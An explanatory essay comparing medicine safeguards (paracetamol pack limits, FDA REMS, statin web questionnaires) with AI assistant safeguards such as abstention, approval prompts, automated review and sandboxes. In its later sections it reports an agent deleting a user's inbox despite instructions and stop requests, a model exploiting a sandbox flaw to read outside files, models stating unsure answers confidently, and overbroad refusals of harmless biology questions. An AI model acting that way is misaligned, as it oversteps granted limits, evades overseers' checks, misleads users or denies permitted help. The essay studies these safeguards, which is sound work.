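Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in overdose. Better labels may help people who take too much by mistake, but they are unlikely to stop someone who does so deliberately. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Many people treated in hospital after an overdose had told researchers that they acted on impulse and used medicine already in the house. Smaller packs would leave less paracetamol in the house during a crisis.

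In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013) compared deaths in England and Wales in the 11¼ years after the pack-size law with the number projected from the earlier trend. They counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent that involved paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, and estimated 17 fewer per quarter (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of 43%. That amounts to 765 fewer deaths over the whole period.

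The main estimate depends partly on the assumption that the earlier trend in deaths would have continued without the law. Under the more conservative assumption that deaths would not have risen any further, the estimated reduction was 35%.

Hospital visits for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not decline, so the law does not seem to have worked by preventing overdoses. It may have made them smaller, as earlier research by the same group had found. Registrations for liver transplants fell by 61% in the main analysis, but the fall was not significant in the conservative analysis, and transplants themselves did not fall significantly. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a Scottish study, mistakenly gives 61% as the fall in deaths and transplants.

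Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had earlier questioned whether the law was responsible. They found that paracetamol deaths dropped by 2.69 per million people after the law, from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly, which suggests a wider decline in fatal poisonings.

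The comparison with aspirin is weak because the law restricted aspirin packs too, so deaths from both drugs should have fallen if the law worked. Antidepressants are a better comparison because they were prescription-only and the pack limits did not apply to them. The difference between the drops in paracetamol and antidepressant deaths was not statistically significant (p = .108).

However, Morgan and colleagues also conclude that there was little evidence that paracetamol deaths fell more than non-drug suicides. Their own results suggest otherwise, because the ratio of non-drug suicides to paracetamol deaths jumped significantly after the law (p = .025), which they attribute to the fall in paracetamol deaths.

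Morgan and colleagues used 12 annual figures, while Hawton and colleagues used 68 quarterly ones. The second, longer study found that deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, without the sudden drop seen for paracetamol in late 1998. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, the remaining reduction would be about 24% (1 − 0.57/0.75). This adjustment is crude, and allowing for other poisonings made little difference in Hawton and colleagues' model. But the sudden drop disappeared when they moved the starting point to January 1998, when manufacturers began changing their packs.

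Buckley and Gunnell (2007) also responded to Morgan and colleagues in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* They pointed out that average annual deaths had fallen from 212 to 154, and said readers might understandably find the negative conclusion puzzling. Gunnell later worked on the study with Hawton, so the two defences of the law are not fully independent.

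Evidence from Scotland supports the sceptics, because *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports no such benefits there under the same limits. Still, the law probably reduced deaths in England and Wales, since the drop was larger than for other drugs and there is a plausible reason for it. The figure of 765 is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

Smaller packs also leave some needs unmet. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses but considers them unlikely to prevent repeated overdoses, for which it recommends aftercare. Accidental poisonings in the study had higher rates of liver injury and death than intentional ones. People who take too much by accident may not know the limit, so the education about safe dosing that the researchers suggest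 could still help them.

### Tests, registration and certified prescribers

A pack limit applies equally to every buyer. For some prescription drugs, the FDA has instead required checks on each patient, through programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). The table shows the main check in three of them.

| Drug | Danger | Check before supply |
|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin, for severe acne | Severe birth defects | Negative pregnancy test before each month's supply, for patients who could become pregnant |
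| Fast-acting fentanyl, for cancer pain | Can stop the breathing of people not used to opioids | Certified prescriber confirms that the patient already tolerates opioids |
| Clozapine, for schizophrenia | Can severely reduce the white blood cells that fight infection | Regular blood counts, reported to a central registry |

The checks rely on different kinds of evidence. A pregnancy test or a blood count measures the patient's condition, much as a car's sensors measure the road. For fentanyl, the programme depends on the prescriber's judgment of the patient's opioid history. If the prescriber is wrong, the patient can meet every formal requirement and still receive a drug that is dangerous for them. Registration and certification show that people completed the steps, but not that they understood the danger.

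These checks can interrupt treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. If 1% of required blood counts arrived late because of missed appointments or clerical errors, and each late result held up the next supply, about 23% of clozapine patients who need weekly counts for six months would have at least one interruption (1 − 0.99²⁶). Interruptions matter because doctors often prescribe clozapine when other drugs have failed.

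The FDA ended the clozapine programme in 2025. It concluded that the programme was no longer necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and expected its removal to improve access. Doctors should still monitor blood counts, but this again depends on their following instructions. Dusetzina and colleagues' review found that advice to monitor patients had only modest, short-lived effects on monitoring, which is some reason to check whether doctors keep doing it.

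There has been little evidence on whether such programmes change what doctors prescribe. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* examined two anaemia drugs that can increase the risk of death and blood clots in cancer patients. The FDA required boxed warnings and later a programme that required patient consent. The researchers noted that nobody had yet reported how use changed after a programme introduced a consent requirement. It is also hard to tell which measures had an effect when a regulator adds several warnings and restrictions to the same drug over a few years.

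### Statins without a prescription

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart disease, but fewer than half of eligible Americans take them. Selling them without a prescription could reach more people, if buyers can tell whether the drug suits them. In the label study for lovastatin, very few of the participants who thought they could start at once met every criterion.

Merck's application to sell lovastatin without a prescription failed because its study did not convince the FDA's advisers that consumers could decide appropriately whether to take the drug. FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Rejects OTC Mevacor* reports that the advisers voted 11–2 that the study had not shown this, and 10–2 against approval, with one abstention, at the third meeting held on the drug. Other attempts to sell statins without a prescription failed mainly for the same reason, according to Cleveland Clinic's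 *Technology-assisted approach shows success in pinpointing candidates for nonprescription statin therapy*.

For a trial called TACTiC, researchers replaced the buyer's own judgment with a web questionnaire. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) describes how it worked:

1. People entered their medical history, current medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol. Those who didn't know their levels received instructions on how to find out.
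2. The app told them that they could use the drug, could not use it, or should ask a doctor.
3. Only people in the first group, and those in the third who confirmed that they had asked a doctor, could buy it. They could order up to 90 days' supply of rosuvastatin.
4. Before each reorder, they had to complete a shorter version of the questionnaire.

The trial had 1,196 participants. Clinicians who had not seen the app's recommendations interviewed the participants and made their own assessments, which agreed with the app's initial result in 90.7% of cases. At the final assessment, after six months of treatment, agreement was 98.1%. Participants' LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by 35.5% on average, which suggests that most of them took the tablets.

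Initial agreement was 90.7%, so the app and the clinician disagreed on about 111 people. The overall figure doesn't show how many of them the app wrongly approved, which could endanger a patient, and how many it wrongly turned away, which mainly denies them convenient access. Both assessments also relied on what participants reported, so someone who forgot to mention a medicine to the app could have forgotten to tell the clinician too.

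AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded the trial. The trial had a single arm, as *ACC.24* (2024) notes, so no group bought the drug using only the label. The app probably did better than a label would have, because label-only studies of statins had gone badly, but the trial cannot show by how much. Only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, and all of them needed internet access.

In December 2024, the FDA issued a rule that allows companies to sell drugs with an "additional condition" that buyers must meet. The rule took effect on 27 May 2025, according to Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*. Elisabeth Walther of the FDA said a buyer "isn't going to be able to just pick this drug off the shelf".

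Theresa Michele, who heads the FDA's office for non-prescription drugs, told companies to write a complete label, improve it and test it on consumers before proposing an additional condition such as a questionnaire. They can propose one if the tests show that the label alone is not enough. The FDA thus turns to enforcing a limit when disclosure has failed to make consumers understand it.

As of late July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drugs under the rule. A consultant quoted by Hayes in October 2025 said that AstraZeneca "is or will likely be the first to apply", so it is unclear whether the company had applied by then. The rule was still on the FDA's agenda in April 2026, when the agency held a public meeting on access to non-prescription drugs (transcript in Duke-Margolis, *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs*, 2026).

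*Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a trade association for consumer health products finds the FDA's demands for consumer studies unclear and too burdensome. The association also argues that part of the rule is unlawful because it lets companies sell the same drug both on prescription and with an additional condition. Makers of generic drugs worry that the rule could make it harder to enter the market.

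The trade association's strongest point is that the FDA often doesn't compare consumers' performance with what happens under prescription. The cisapride figures support this, since at least 24% of users at every site had a contraindication in the year after a boxed warning, even though the drug required a prescription. A web questionnaire that makes some mistakes could still be safer than a busy doctor working from memory. The comparison would also have to count what else doctors do, such as noticing an unrelated illness, which a questionnaire for one drug would miss.

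### What carries over to software

Repeated checks are easy to apply to automated systems. TACTiC participants had to answer questions again before each reorder, because their health or medicines might have changed. Driver assistance software can repeat its checks throughout a drive with little inconvenience to the driver. Software can also limit how much a person uses at once, as pack sizes do for medicines, for instance by ending a session after a set time.

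Software has an advantage in some ways, because a car can measure its own speed, whereas a questionnaire depends on accurate answers from the buyer. But a pharmacy can refuse a sale before the customer takes anything, and the customer usually has time to see a doctor. A driver whose car reaches one of its limits at speed may have only seconds to react.

The pharmacist is harder to replace, because a pharmacist can notice that a customer seems confused, ask a question that nobody wrote in advance, and refuse the sale. Car owners have nobody to do this when they switch on driver assistance. The carmaker usually writes the rule, builds the check and profits when people use the feature, so it has a reason to make the check lenient. TACTiC's app had no pharmacist either, but the FDA's rule requires a company to satisfy the agency that such a check works before it can sell the drug.

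American carmakers face no similar review of their Level 2 systems before sale, and they don't have to start with a complete list of limits. Michele said that when companies apply to drop a prescription requirement, one of the biggest problems is their "cherry-picking the warnings and precautions you like". Under her sequence, Ford would have had to put the 65 mph limit in the manual, then test whether drivers understood it, and add a safeguard if they did not.

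## AI assistants that decline, check or confine instead of warning

The maker of an AI assistant can add safeguards that work while the assistant is running, even if the user doesn't know where the assistant fails. The FDA asks drug companies to begin with a complete label, but the maker of an AI assistant could not do this because many of the assistant's errors follow no simple rule.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can guarantee at best | What it leaves uncertain |
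|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The assistant withholds answers that are too likely to be wrong | A limit on the average error rate | Whether a particular answer is right |
| Friction | The user must wait or decide before seeing the answer | Time to think | Whether the user thinks |
| Approval prompt | The assistant pauses until the user allows an action | No action of that kind without a click | Whether the user understood the request |
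| Access limit | Software blocks certain files, accounts or websites | Blocked actions fail, if the software and settings are sound | Whether permitted actions are what the user wanted |
| Topic or age restriction | Software refuses or redirects certain requests or users | The same treatment for everyone it flags | Whether it flags the right ones |

### Declining to answer

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives two standard measures of abstention. If an assistant receives N questions and gives C correct answers and E wrong ones, then

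coverage = (C + E) / N, and error rate = E / (C + E).

Suppose an assistant answers all 1,000 questions it is asked and gets 100 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 10%. The developer then withholds the 200 lowest-confidence answers, which contain 60 of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in 800 answers, so coverage falls to 80% and the error rate to 5%. Users also no longer see the 140 correct answers among those withheld.

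The benefit depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the developer had withheld 200 answers at random, about 20 of them would have been wrong, and the error rate among the remaining answers would have stayed at 10%.

In the example, the developer gives up 140 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times (140/60) as much harm as a right one does good, which is likely for questions about drug interactions but not for film recommendations.

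A developer can also give a statistical guarantee on the error rate, using the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). The developer tests the assistant on questions with known answers, estimates the error rate at each confidence threshold and adds a margin for chance. The developer then chooses the threshold that lets the assistant answer the most questions while still meeting the target error rate. If the test produced 40 errors in 800 answers, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 6.5%, so the developer could guarantee an error rate below 7% but not below 5%. The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the test, but the public asks a general assistant about almost anything.

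### How well current models decline

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched in October 2026, tests factual recall and does not penalise models for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

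In late 2025 the rate for Gemini 3 Pro was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. That probably explains little of the improvement, because the rate excludes questions that models answer correctly.

A low hallucination rate can still come with many unanswered questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, on which 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, its published figures imply the following for the model with the best net score and the most accurate model:

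| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Error rate among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

For every 100 questions, someone who switched from Gemini to Claude would get about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Everyday error rates should be much lower for both models, because the benchmark leaves out questions that most models can answer.

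Newer models don't always decline to answer more often than older ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The company also reports finding "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Researchers had seen a similar gap in earlier models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable questions but often failed to decline the unsolvable ones. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining,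 by 24% on average. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

These findings support measuring a model's confidence separately and withholding low-confidence answers, rather than relying on the model to decline. Developers would still have to decide how many correct answers to withhold along with the wrong ones.

### Making users decide first

An interface can also slow the user down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

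In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting advice. In one, people chose an answer themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the others, they had to click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

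| Design | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice too, as some disclaimers do.

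The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But when asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, people rated the forcing designs only slightly lower than the ordinary ones (3.62 versus 3.78), and the difference was not statistically significant. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex. The study took about 15 minutes and paid its participants, and people who use an assistant all day might be much less patient.

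Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped other people on the full task, which required choosing both an ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the first group's success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the difference in benefit depends on which part of the task is measured.

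Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. When Bo and colleagues left out a language model's final answer, people seemed to accept less of its advice, whether right or wrong.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also suits some questions better than others. Anyone can guess which food on a plate has the most carbohydrates, but someone who asks what an unfamiliar symptom means may have no initial answer to compare with the AI's.

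### Asking before acting

An AI agent can run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf, so its mistakes can do damage before the user has read anything. Many agents therefore ask for approval before certain actions.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. High approval rates don't prove that users aren't paying attention, since a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently scrutinise some requests.

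Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Habituation would produce that decline, but it could also arise because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, such a low detection rate is strong evidence against relying on approval prompts alone.

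Knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't show that awareness made developers less careful, but it does suggest that telling them about the risks would not be enough to make them review actions closely.

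Some prompts also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

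In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Other users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

### Rules set in advance and automated review

Users could set rules in advance instead of answering every prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

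The rules gave the weakest protection. The third group, which used them, blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. The implied blocking rates were roughly 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for automated review. People in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

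The people who set rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but allowed more excessive actions, so prompt fatigue can't explain the difference between these groups. They may have felt protected by their rules, though the experiment did not test that.

Yan's participants also answered prompts far better than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 actions to judge, each described in plain language, and supervising the agent was their only task. Approval prompts may work reasonably well when they are few and clear and users are not busy with something else.

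Anthropic now uses automated review by default for most Claude Code users. A second model checks each risky action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's experiment. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

It is less certain how well the reviewing model catches actual mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

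### Instructions and boundaries

Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If the email service had given the agent read-only access, any attempt to delete messages would have failed.

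*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems. Some rely on an AI model to comply with a rule or detect violations, and the results can vary from one occasion to the next. Others enforce the rule with ordinary code or require the user to decide. None of the 21 fully combined reliable enforcement with precisely defined rules and little effort for the user.

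A sandbox sets fixed limits on which files and network addresses an agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, users might read each one more carefully.

Sandboxing an assistant takes setup work and limits what it can do. Anthropic says users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks needing network access break its isolation. Users who respond by loosening the restrictions too much lose much of the protection.

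A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from taking a permitted action that is wrong. An agent with access to a project folder can still delete the wrong file there, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Backups would help with that kind of error. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or actions that users could undo.

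Sandboxes can also fail. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Sandboxes therefore need testing and repair like any other software, but they still have an important advantage over instructions because they do not rely on the model to comply.

### Restricting topics and ages

Companies also restrict what assistants will discuss, and with whom. Software has to infer whether a request is dangerous or a user is a child, and it can mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one or an adult for a child, or vice versa.

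*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that requests flagged by Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Programmers who used Fable 5 through their own software received a refusal unless they enabled the same fallback. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. A biology student could therefore get a weaker answer to a harmless question.

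Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Anyone who read only the answer could attribute Opus 4.8's mistakes to Fable 5, which is a form of mode confusion. A notice beside the answer would prevent this.

Stricter safeguards can also affect how a model talks to users. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

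Age checks produce many false alarms when most users are adults. Suppose an assistant has a million users, 5% of them under 18, and its age check catches 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults (the numbers are invented). The assistant would restrict 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, and miss 5,000 minors. Letting adults prove their age would correct many of the errors, but they would have to hand over personal information.

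People who are refused may switch to a less restricted product, such as a model they can run on their own computer without a company's filter. The first company would then record fewer harmful conversations even if the same conversations continued elsewhere. It usually can't see where former users went, so it can't tell from its own records how much harm the restriction prevented. This objection is stronger against restricting harmless topics than against restricting dangerous help that other products can't provide.

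### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on disclosure and design, but the main ones apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. A general assistant does not become high-risk just because it can give a wrong answer.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the remaining risks, where appropriate, and provide information about the system. Under Article 13, that information includes instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.

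Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

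The instructions are mainly for organisations that use the system, such as an employer or a bank. The Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone asking a chatbot about a rash would not be entitled to the instructions. A separate rule requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, but knowing that does not help them judge whether its answer is right.

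The Act also does not require a user test like the one for medicine leaflets. A provider could build an approval prompt and a stop button, and explain both in clear instructions, without measuring how often users catch a dangerous action. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, but 86% approved the dangerous one. Regulators could ask providers for this kind of evidence when deciding whether human oversight is effective.
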